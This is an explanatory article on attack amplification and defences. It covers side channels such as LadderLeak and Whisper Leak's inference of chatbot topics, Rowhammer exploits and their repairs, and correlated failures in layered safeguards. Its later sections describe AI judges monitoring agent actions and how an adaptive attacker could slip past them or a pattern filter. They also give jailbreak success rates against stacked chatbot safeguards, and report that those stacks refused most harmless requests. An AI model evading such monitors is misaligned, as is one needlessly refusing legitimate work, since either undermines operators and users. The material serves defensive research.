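| Curve | Leak per signature | Wrong readings | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 1 bit | None | 537 million | 113 hours |
| P-192 | 1 bit | 1% | 34 billion | 52 hours |
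| sect163r1 | 1 bit | None | 8.4 million | 7 hours |
| sect163r1 | 1 bit | 2.7% | 17 million | 42 hours |
| sect163r1 | 2 bits | None | 1,024 | 2 hours |

On the smaller curve, a second leaked bit cut the number of signatures by a factor of about 8,000. The rows for P-192 overstate the effect of wrong readings, because an attacker can also use more signatures to reduce computing time, and the second run did so. Both curves are smaller than the 256-bit curves in common use. OpenSSL's developers fixed the leak in April 2020, four months after the researchers reported it.

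A precaution can itself create the repetition an attacker needs. Some software calculates the nonce from the message and the key to guard against a faulty random number generator, so signing the same message twice produces the same nonce. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (February 2026) points out that an attacker who measures power use can then watch the same secret operation again and again. This undoes much of the protection that a fresh nonce gives against noisy measurements. According to earlier results cited in the paper, an attacker who knows a few leading bits of each nonce needs only 32 to 64 signatures to recover the key, even on common 256-bit curves.

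### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

The secret can be something other than a key, such as the topic of a question to a chatbot. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone on the network, such as an internet provider, still sees the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic.

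Researchers sent up to 21,716 questions to each of 28 models. Of these, 10,000 asked whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings, and the rest covered unrelated subjects. The researchers trained programs called classifiers to sort the conversations by their packet patterns, then tested them on wordings held back from training. A score of 100% would mean catching every target conversation with no false alarms. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

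Real eavesdroppers look for much rarer conversations. For one target among 10,000 others, McDonald and Bar Or projected that on 17 models an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their published figures are consistent with a test on only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among those would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to less than 5%. The researchers also advise a conservative reading.

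Repetition could make even the weaker classifier useful. Suppose it catches a fifth of target conversations and wrongly flags one in 2,300 others. An observer follows ten conversations per person and acts only on people with at least two flags. He catches 62% of those who raise the topic every time, and wrongly picks out about 1 in 120,000 of the rest. If one person in 10,000 is a target, 88% of the people he acts on are targets. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but an accountant who often asks about tax might be wrongly flagged repeatedly. McDonald and Bar Or expected that watching the same user repeatedly would strengthen the attack, but didn't test it. They found that classifiers improved with more training data.

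### Defences that change the arithmetic

The obvious defence is to add noise, such as a random delay before each reply. Kocher calculated that if an attacker needs 1,000 measurements when the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to 10 million. The number of measurements grows with the square of the noise, so 100 times more noise makes the attack 10,000 times longer. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of searching for it, so 14 extra bits would multiply that work by more than 10,000. The delay would also make every honest user wait several seconds. Kocher thought 10 million measurements were more than most attackers could gather, but still not an adequate margin.

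Several defences against Whisper Leak are of this kind. Adding random text to the packets lowered a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on one model. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect on another model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens (words or parts of words) in groups of five or more worked better on most of the models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but that better ones could change this.

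A limit on attempts caps the number of observations an attacker can combine. With an advantage of 0.001, an attacker who gets 1,000 observations is right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a single observation. The limit has to apply to the secret, because an attacker can get around a limit on each account or internet address by using more of them. A limit also protects a large group of secrets less well than a single one. If the permitted attempts give an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance against each of a million users, and he doesn't care which of them he hits, he can expect 100 victims.

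Defenders can also cap n by changing the secret often, because observations of an old key are usually useless against a new one. Kocher's attack doesn't work if the computer picks a new secret exponent for every operation. But this defence works only if defenders change the secret that the attacker is learning. New RC4 keys gave no protection, because the bias was in the cipher and the cookie stayed the same. AlFardan and colleagues found that limiting a cookie's lifetime, or the number of times a browser may send it, did work against their attacks, at least for the time being. In LadderLeak, the attacker was learning the long-term key, which stayed the same even though the nonce changed with every signature.

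Slowing an attacker down protects a secret only if the secret expires before the attack finishes. RC4 NOMORE notes that an attacker can spread his requests over time. At a tenth of the speed, a 75-hour attack takes about a month, which gives good protection to a cookie that expires overnight but none to one that lasts a year.

Other defences reduce ε itself. Constant-time code takes the same time whatever the secret is, so an attacker learns nothing from its running time. Such code is difficult to write and maintain, partly because a compiler may remove a dummy step whose result is never used. Brumley and Boneh found that adding six no-op instructions to their test program could reverse the direction of the timing difference for one bit. A program that passes a timing test may therefore fail it after a small update.

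They preferred blinding, in which the server multiplies each incoming number by a fresh random one before decrypting it and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which number the server is working on, so he can't relate the timings to his guesses. Blinding defeated their attack, though it slows decryption by 2 to 10%, and OpenSSL made it the default because of their work. Even with blinding, the average decryption time can still reveal how many of the exponent's bits are 1.

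### When repetition fails

The formula for n assumes that the observations are independent. If they share a source of error, repeating them doesn't remove it. If any two observations have a correlation of just 0.01, n of them are equivalent to only n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds 100 however large n becomes. With an advantage of 0.01, the accuracy of the attacker's majority vote would level off at about 58%. Attackers can sometimes avoid this by varying what they measure. Brumley and Boneh timed several hundred neighbouring numbers because timing one number endlessly would have given them a very precise but unhelpful answer.

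Amplification also fails if the secret isn't used often enough. LadderLeak's attack on P-192 uses 537 million signatures. A server that makes 1,000 signatures a second produces that many in about six days, but an identity card that signs ten documents a day would need about 147,000 years. The same leak can therefore be serious in one device and harmless in another, unless someone finds a method that needs far fewer signatures.

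Repetition can also help the defender, because each observation is another chance to detect the attacker. If each observation carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of detection, and detection ends the attack, the attacker has only a 10% chance of completing 23,000 of them. At 1 in 1,000 he has practically no chance, so an alarm that misses 999 attempts out of 1,000 is still good enough. This works well against an attacker who has to send a million strange queries to a server, but it doesn't help against one who only listens, like the observer in Whisper Leak, because he sends nothing that could set off an alarm.

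## Rowhammer: how a margin in memory chips was attacked and repaired, 2014 to 2026

Computers keep the data they are working on in chips called DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A program that reads the same places in DRAM often enough can change data stored next to them, including data it has no permission to access. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. Since 2014, researchers have measured how many reads this takes, manufacturers have repaired their chips, and researchers have found ways around most of the repairs.

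### How a memory cell loses its bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The memory controller, a circuit usually in the processor, therefore refreshes every row of cells at least once every 64 milliseconds by reading the row and writing the full charge back. All cells in a row share a wire. To read any of them, the controller opens the row by raising the voltage on this wire, and it must close the row before opening another in the same bank, or block of rows. Each opening slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes some of their cells leak faster. If the controller opens one row often enough before its neighbours' next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

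The safety margin is the gap between how many times ordinary programs open a row and how many openings it takes to flip a bit. Ordinary programs rarely open the same row thousands of times in a few milliseconds. The processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, so most repeated reads never reach the DRAM, and the controller can serve many reads from a row that is already open.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that a program can easily get past both obstacles. Their program read two addresses in different rows of the same bank and cleared them from the cache after each read, which forced the controller to open and close the two rows in turn. In tests on one memory module (a small circuit board that holds several chips), it flipped 16,000 to 23,000 bits when run on each of three Intel processors and 59 when run on an AMD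 processor. A second program read only one address, so the row stayed open and no bits flipped.

The team then tested 129 modules from three major manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them (85%), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The lowest threshold they measured, on three of the most vulnerable modules, was 139,000 openings within one refresh interval.

Chip makers had long known that memory cells can disturb each other, and they tested for it. In one published factory test, called "hammer", the tester writes to each cell a thousand times and checks its neighbours. A chip that fails after a row is opened 139,000 times has a safety factor of 139 relative to that test. But a program can open a row about 1.14 million times between refreshes, which reduces the safety factor to 0.12. Allan (2015) pointed out in *Row Hammering*, a post for the chip-design company Synopsys, that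 the conditions for the effect are so rare in normal operation that nobody knew about it until fairly recently. The margin was therefore adequate for ordinary use but far too small against an attacker who chooses the load.

Testing for the leakiest cells would not have found the vulnerable ones. In one module, Kim, Daly and colleagues identified 984,000 cells that lost their charge unusually fast when left alone, but only 700 of them also flipped under hammering.

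### Smaller cells, smaller margin

Manufacturers make memory cheaper by making cells smaller and packing them closer together. A smaller cell holds less charge and is subject to more interference from its neighbours. In *Revisiting RowHammer*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020) measured how easily bits flipped in 1,580 chips, with the Rowhammer protections they could access switched off. They opened the rows on both sides of the target, which is the most damaging pattern for a given row. The table gives the fewest times each neighbouring row had to be opened to flip a bit. DDR3 and DDR4 are successive generations of computer memory, and LPDDR4 is a low-power version for phones and thin laptops.

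| Memory type | Older chips | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 69,200 | 22,400 |
| DDR4 | 17,500 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | 16,800 | 4,800 |

The most sensitive chip needed 9,600 openings in total, 4,800 on each side. Within the table, the threshold falls by a factor of 14. The 9,600 total isn't directly comparable with the 139,000 openings of 2014, which were all of a single row. At about 50 nanoseconds per opening, 9,600 openings take about half a millisecond, so an attacker could repeat them more than a hundred times between refreshes.

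### From a flipped bit to control of a computer

Even after the 2014 measurements, most people regarded Rowhammer as a reliability problem, according to *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), InfoconDB's summary of a conference talk. Bit flips seemed too random for an attacker to use.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, showed that this was wrong. They tested 29 laptops and saw bit flips on 15. On a vulnerable machine, a program without special permissions could use the flips to take over the Linux operating system.

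The attack targeted page tables, the lists in which an operating system records which parts of memory each program may use. These tables are stored in the same DRAM as everything else. The attacking program looks for a memory cell whose bit it can reliably flip, then makes the operating system fill most of the memory with the program's own page tables, so that one of them probably lands on that cell. Flipping the bit changes an address in that table. Because most of the memory now holds the program's page tables, the new address probably leads to one of them. The program can then edit that table to give itself access to all of the memory.

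The attacker can choose a useful cell in advance because the flips are repeatable. Kim, Daly and colleagues found that between 73% and 78% of vulnerable cells flipped in all ten rounds. The attacker also doesn't need a bug in the operating system, because software protections, including those backed by mathematical proofs, assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

### The repairs to main memory

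The simplest repair is to refresh the memory more often, which gives an attacker less time. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in under five minutes. After they updated the BIOS, the basic software that configures the hardware, flipping a bit took almost 40 minutes. They suspected that the update had increased the refresh rate. To stop all flips in the worst module of 2014, the controller would have had to refresh it every 8.2 milliseconds. Refreshing at that rate would raise the share of time that memory spends on refreshes from the normal 1.4% to 4.5% up to between 11% and 35%.

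Servers usually have error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits with each 64-bit word. The usual code can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two, but three or more can go unnoticed. This protects well against random failure, because two independent faults rarely hit the same word. Kim, Daly and colleagues checked three hammered modules for uncorrectable words and found them in all three. The worst module had 9.7 million words with one flipped bit, 181,856 with two and 2,266 with three or more. If its 10 million flips had been scattered by chance, about 180,000 words would have had two and about 2,200 would have had three or more. Coincidence therefore explains nearly all of the uncorrectable words. The code failed because hammering caused far more errors than the code's designers had planned for.

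An attacker can look for vulnerable bits instead of waiting for several in one word to flip by chance. The difficulty is that two flips in one word usually crash the machine, which ruins the attack and may alert the owner. In 2018, researchers in Amsterdam solved this with ECCploit, which uses the extra time taken to correct an error as a side channel. A program flips bits one at a time and learns from the delays which ones are vulnerable, while the error-correcting code repairs each flip. The program then flips three vulnerable bits in the same word together. ECCploit worked on DDR3 servers, and a later attack, ECC.fail, brought Rowhammer to DDR4 servers with ECC.

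The manufacturers' main protection for DDR4 was targeted row refresh (TRR). The chip tracks rows that the controller opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Tracking every row would take a lot of circuitry, so the chip tracks only a few. In 2020, a testing program called TRRespass hammered many rows at once, so that some went untracked, and flipped bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. A year later, Blacksmith, a program that opened different rows at different rates and times, flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules tested.

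The two samples differed, but most of the rise from 31% to 100% probably came from a better search for patterns, because the modules still relied on the same kind of protection. Seaborn and Dullien had warned in 2015 that testing cannot prove a machine is invulnerable.

With DDR5, manufacturers improved the tracking and increased the refresh rate, but avoided disclosing which protections they used. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, many people came to believe that DDR5 had effectively solved the problem. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how the undisclosed protections behave. They found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attacker has to keep in step with thousands of refreshes, and their attack does this by correcting its timing whenever it slips.

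The researchers announced Phoenix in September 2025. It worked against all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it could take full control of a computer in less than two minutes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this as the first such takeover of a standard desktop computer with DDR5. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, but the ETH Zurich team told The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that it doesn't stop Rowhammer. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, so the test doesn't show how well other manufacturers' DDR5 resists the attack.

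### Graphics cards repeat the pattern

Graphics processors (GPUs), which also train and run AI models, have their own memory. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first practical Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. They flipped only eight bits, but this was enough to reduce the accuracy of an AI model on the card. Nvidia recommended switching on ECC, which reduces performance by about 10%, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

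In April 2026, two independent teams published much stronger attacks. According to *GDDRHammer et GeForge*, a French report on them, the GDDRHammer team studied 25 cards and produced an average of 129 flips per memory bank, 64 times as many as earlier work. GeForge produced 1,171 flips on Nvidia's RTX 3060 and 202 on its RTX A6000. Both attacks altered the card's page tables so that a program on the card could read and write the computer's main memory.

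GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. Most computers leave it off by default. A third attack that month, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on. As Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) explains, the attacker corrupted data in areas that the IOMMU allowed the card to use. Bugs in Nvidia's driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges, then caused the driver to write where it shouldn't.

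ECC was still the recommended protection for the cards themselves. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (2026) used uneven hammering patterns to attack cards that had ECC switched on. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, notes that Nvidia had by then been presenting ECC as the answer for a year. On graphics cards, an attack on the recommended repair came 14 months after the first bit flips, compared with about four years on main memory. Many of the techniques the later teams needed already existed.

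### Refreshing at random or counting every row

TRR fails when an attacker learns which rows the chip overlooks. If the controller chose the rows to refresh at random, there would be no pattern to learn. Kim, Daly and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called PARA, in 2014. Each time a row closes, the controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during N closings is

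(1 − p/2)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this probability is about 2 in 10²². Even an attacker who hammered without pause for a year would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of flipping a bit.

With the same p, PARA would be almost useless for the most sensitive chip of 2020. That chip's N is 9,600, which raises the chance that an attempt succeeds to about 1 in 120. An attacker can try again every half millisecond, so would probably succeed within a second. Raising p to 0.01 would restore the original protection, because the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N. But the extra refreshes slow programs down. In 2014, the average slowdown was 0.2% with p = 0.005. Kim, Patel and colleagues estimated an average slowdown of 8% for PARA on the most sensitive chip they had tested. For a future chip that flips after 128 openings on each side, the slowdown would be 80% even with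 the existing method that worked best at low thresholds.

A chip that counted every opening of every row would not miss any row being hammered. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues thought this would be too expensive, because a computer has millions of rows. Ten years later, JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added per-row activation counting (PRAC) to the DDR5 standard. Each row has extra cells that hold its own counter. When a count approaches a set limit, the chip signals the controller to pause and refreshes the row's neighbours. If the counts are exact, the limit is low enough and the refreshes come in time, no access pattern can flip a bit. Updating a counter each time a row is opened slows programs, and the pauses slow them further. Owners of existing memory can't add the counters with a software update.

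PRAC's guarantee depends on how manufacturers implement it. In 2024, Qureshi and Qazi broke Panopticon, an earlier design that the standard builds on. Panopticon put rows that had reached the limit into a queue, and an attacker could keep opening a row while it waited there.

The pauses can also leak information. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025), which *Loaded Dice* (2026) cites, describes timing attacks on PRAC. An attacker whose program detects these pauses can infer something about how other programs are using the memory. A defence meant to stop attackers changing data can thus help them read it, much as error correction helped ECCploit.

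The limit is also hard to choose. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues kept a row open during many reads on three modules and saw no flips, so flips seemed to depend on the number of openings. In 2023, other researchers described RowPress, in which keeping a row open for longer allows bits to flip after far fewer openings. A limit that is safe for short openings may therefore be too high for long ones, unless the chip also accounts for how long the row stays open. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) finds that existing physical models still don't fully explain the observed flips. The shuttle officials who measured O-ring erosion had a similar problem, because its depth was only part of what made a ring fail.

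### Why there are so few known attacks

All of these attacks come from researchers. Sims wrote in 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack against real victims. When AMD slowed down DDR5 memory to guard against Rowhammer, Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), called the attack hypothetical and noted that ordinary users were already feeling the effects of the repair. It is reasonable to ask whether millions of people should accept slower computers to guard against an attack with no known victims in twelve years. Google, which learned of GPUBreach before publication, paid its discoverers a $600 reward.

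The objection holds for most home users. An attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine before he can hammer its memory, and by then he usually has simpler options. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) makes this point about the attacks on graphics cards. The same column describes malicious software found in more than 50 apps in Google's official Android store. The software used 22 exploits, and Android's developers had fixed all the underlying flaws by May 2021. The criminals were relying on phones that nobody had updated, which is far easier than synchronising an attack with thousands of memory refreshes.

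But the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the margin is adequate. Blacksmith measured the margin directly and found it too small, for a chosen access pattern, in all 40 DDR4 modules tested. The lack of known attacks mostly shows that criminals have easier methods. It may also show that victims don't recognise the attack, because a flipped bit can look like an ordinary memory fault. Seaborn and Dullien could detect aggressive hammering from the unusual number of reads that missed the cache, but they expected attackers to adapt.

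The objection is also weaker for computers that strangers share. A cloud customer can legitimately run programs on the same machine as other customers, so he already has the access that someone attacking a home computer would first need to gain. Hackaday names large AI customers and shared hosting as most likely to be at risk. An attacker on a shared machine may have few easier routes to another customer's data, especially if the cloud company fixes its software promptly. Rowhammer then becomes more attractive even if the chips stay the same, and more so if developing an attack no longer takes a team of specialists.

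## When the protection of several layers multiplies and when it does not

An attacker who has flipped a bit in a computer's memory may still have to get past other protections before he can do any harm. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the appeal of this product rule with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, whereas a single technique that fails a tenth as often as any of them still fails once in a hundred. But if all ten always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Real layers lie between these extremes, and even a small correlation between their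 failures can make joint failure much more likely.

### The exact formula for two layers

The failure correlation, written ρ, measures how far two layers tend to fail in the same cases. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is exactly

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

To see why, we can assign each layer a value of 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. The product of the two values is 1 only if both layers fail, so its average is the probability of joint failure. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a layer that fails with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

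Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1% if their misses are uncorrelated and 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3. For better layers with the same correlation, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the share of attacks that get through by a much larger factor.

| Each layer misses | Both miss at ρ = 0 | Both miss at ρ = 0.1 | Both miss at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
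| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.030% |

If two layers each miss 0.1% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same attack about 300 times as often as they would if they failed independently. Cutting each layer's miss rate from 10% to 0.1% would reduce joint failures by a factor of 10,000 if the layers failed independently, but at this correlation it reduces them by a factor of only about 120.

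Even when the correlation between two layers' failures is modest, one layer may add no protection. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 10%. The correlation between their failures can't exceed 0.30, because the weaker layer misses many attacks that the stronger one stops. At 0.30, every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds nothing.

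### Common causes, and the wave at Fukushima

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model, in which some failures come from a common cause that disables every layer at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's failures that have such a cause. For two identical layers,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two layers fails with probability p = 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables both (β = 0.1), then both layers fail together with a probability of about 0.0011. The common cause contributes 0.001, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.000081. The total is about 11 times the 0.0001 we would expect if all failures were independent.

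A third identical layer makes it almost impossible for all the layers to fail by coincidence, but the common cause still contributes 0.001, so the total falls by only about 7%. Ten more layers would make almost no further difference. To get below 0.001, engineers have to make the common cause rarer or add a layer it doesn't affect.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the power grid. The reactors that were running shut down as planned, and emergency diesel generators started up. About 50 minutes later a tsunami arrived, and the water rose to some 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The original design from the 1960s had allowed for 3.1 metres. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had since raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. (In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, but the company had not acted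 on this by 2011.)

The water flooded the basements that held most of the generators and wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea. It also knocked out batteries that powered the instruments in the control rooms. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry but were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was in a flooded basement. Only one of the plant's thirteen generators kept supplying power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

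If each generator fails once in a hundred demands, the product rule puts the chance of losing a particular twelve at 1 in 10²⁴. The rule failed here because the generators depended on the same sea wall and, in some cases, the same basements. The safety margin failed with the layers because both relied on the same estimate of the highest wave. INSAG-10, a nuclear guidance document, had specifically warned about flooding 15 years earlier.

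### Programs that fail together without a flood

Layers can also fail together when nothing visible connects them. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the computer uses the majority answer from those programs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than independence predicts (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Later work by Knight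 and Leveson's team attributed most of these coincidences to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometric calculations.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before, which was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, so by the product rule, two programs should fail together on 0.01%. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. Since a tenth of all inputs are hard, both programs fail together on 0.1% of all inputs, ten times as many as predicted. This can happen even if the programmers never copied each other or attended the same course.

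Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task, and the share of tasks on which a mistake gets through is

P(escape) = average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for the writer are also hard for the checker, but it can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. This gives engineers a reason to look for layers that work differently, and assigning separate teams is only a rough way to get them.

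AI makes extra versions of a program easy to produce, so two groups have recently checked whether those versions fail independently. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment, giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests software on its own), language model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 test cases. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

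Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. Results varied widely between groups, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures. The experiment used a single specification that has been in circulation for decades, so versions of it may have been in the models' training data.

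*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, twelve models and five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Votes of five achieved 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% if all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. The problems were short contest exercises with one correct behaviour, so they leave out much of what goes wrong in large software projects.

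### An adversary as the common cause

All these calculations average over inputs that arrive by chance. In 2004, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini extended the argument to security, where the common cause is an adversary. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) draws on this work to describe an opponent who can look for whatever the layers share.

If two uncorrelated layers each miss 10% of possible attacks, together they miss 1%, so an attack picked at random succeeds one time in a hundred. But an attacker who knows which attacks are in that 1% will succeed every time, and one who can keep trying can find such an attack by trial and error. Zero correlation doesn't prevent this. A correlation calculated from ordinary traffic only describes how the layers handle that traffic, and an attacker can send something different.

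The defender's safety then depends on whether any attack gets past both layers and how hard such an attack is to find. Using different kinds of layers helps with both, since an attacker may have to search longer when the layers share fewer weaknesses. But if the layers rely on the same thing, the attacker can target that instead. For example, when several detectors look for the same telltale feature, removing it defeats them all with about as much effort as defeating one. At Fukushima, a saboteur could have ignored the generators and flooded the switchgear.

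### Two AI judges and a rule filter

AI agents can now delete a company's database or publish its passwords with a single command, so many companies check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such checks fail on the same actions. The five layers tested were a rule filter with 174 text patterns and four AI judges, which are language models that read each action and decide whether to allow it. The layers should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 labelled test actions.

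Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. By the product rule, they should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, which gives a failure correlation of about 0.43 by the two-layer formula. The rule filter missed more on its own, 13.4%, but it and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

Yang also converted each result into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. Any two of the four judges equalled 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rule filter and one judge equalled 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second judge from another company made little difference. Models from the American developer OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek together equalled about 1.3 layers.

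This is good evidence that two language models make a poor pair against an agent's stray mistakes. The evidence for the rule filter is weaker. Nobody in the experiment adapted an attack to the layers, and an attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Yang also developed the filter and had used some of the test cases to tune or patch it. On a set of cases outside its intended field, the filter missed 53% of the dangerous actions. On another team's dataset, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of the filter and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A formal test of independence was inconclusive.

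The results also depend on whether a referral to a human counts as catching a dangerous action. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if it does and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure applies only if a person reads the referrals and stops the actions.

### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapted. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. They put seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. Two safeguards checked the prompt for unusual text, and two probes checked the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. A guard model, a separate language model, checked both prompts and answers. The sixth safeguard was an instruction that encouraged the chatbot to refuse, and the seventh sent the chatbot several slightly garbled copies of the prompt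 and took a vote.

Some authors argue that researchers confuse three different results when they say that two safeguards "fail together". An attacker may get the same harmful answers past each safeguard by writing a separate prompt for each. A single prompt may get past each safeguard on its own. Or an attacker may get past all the safeguards running in sequence. None of these results can substitute for another, because a prompt that one safeguard misses may be obvious to the next, and some safeguards change what later ones see.

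With separate prompts for each safeguard, the failure correlations on Vicuna were between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs without the guard model. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected chatbot, the correlation between runs was 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards therefore came from the requests, some of which were easy to get answered regardless of the safeguard. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, and it means that a raw correlation between two safeguards doesn't show that they share a blind spot.

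When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. A designer who saw only the correlation might have removed one as redundant and kept the other, which was equally useless against this attack.

The most practical test was to attack the stack as a whole. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards gave the following results on Vicuna:

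| What Alotaibi and Ahmed measured or predicted | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best single safeguard of the six | 65% |
| All six, predicted from the requests that defeated each one separately | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given 14%. This is far too low, partly because each rate already includes the requests that the chatbot refuses by itself, so the product counts those refusals six times. The more careful prediction of 47% was also too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined safeguards into four pairs, and no pair let through fewer attacks than the better of its two safeguards did alone.

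The guard model seemed to be the exception because it let through only 3% of attacks from a search program that combined stock sentences into prompts. But it let through 19% of attacks from a language model that rewrote the request after seeing the chatbot's reply. The second attack had only about a thirtieth as many tries, so extra effort can't explain its success. The stock sentences apparently resembled a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests looked harmless. A designer who put the 3% into the product rule would have underestimated the second attack's success rate by a factor of about six, even if the layers failed independently.

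The stack also got in the way of ordinary users. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of one set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the chatbot alone. In another sample they refused 398 out of 400. Some requests were refused only when the safeguards ran together, because one safeguard altered the text that another was checking. A company that needs a useful product can't keep adding layers if they cause this many harmless requests to be refused.

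Both chatbots are small and old, and the study covers only single exchanges, so its percentages are a poor guide to the safeguards on current commercial systems. The graders that decided which attacks had succeeded were also imperfect. Even on answers where the automatic grader was consistent, a human reader agreed with it only 79% of the time. The difference between 3% and 19% is too large for grading errors to explain, but they might explain the smaller differences between weak safeguards. Measuring a correlation also requires a fair number of failures, which makes it hardest to do for the most effective safeguards.

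### Alignment techniques compared on paper

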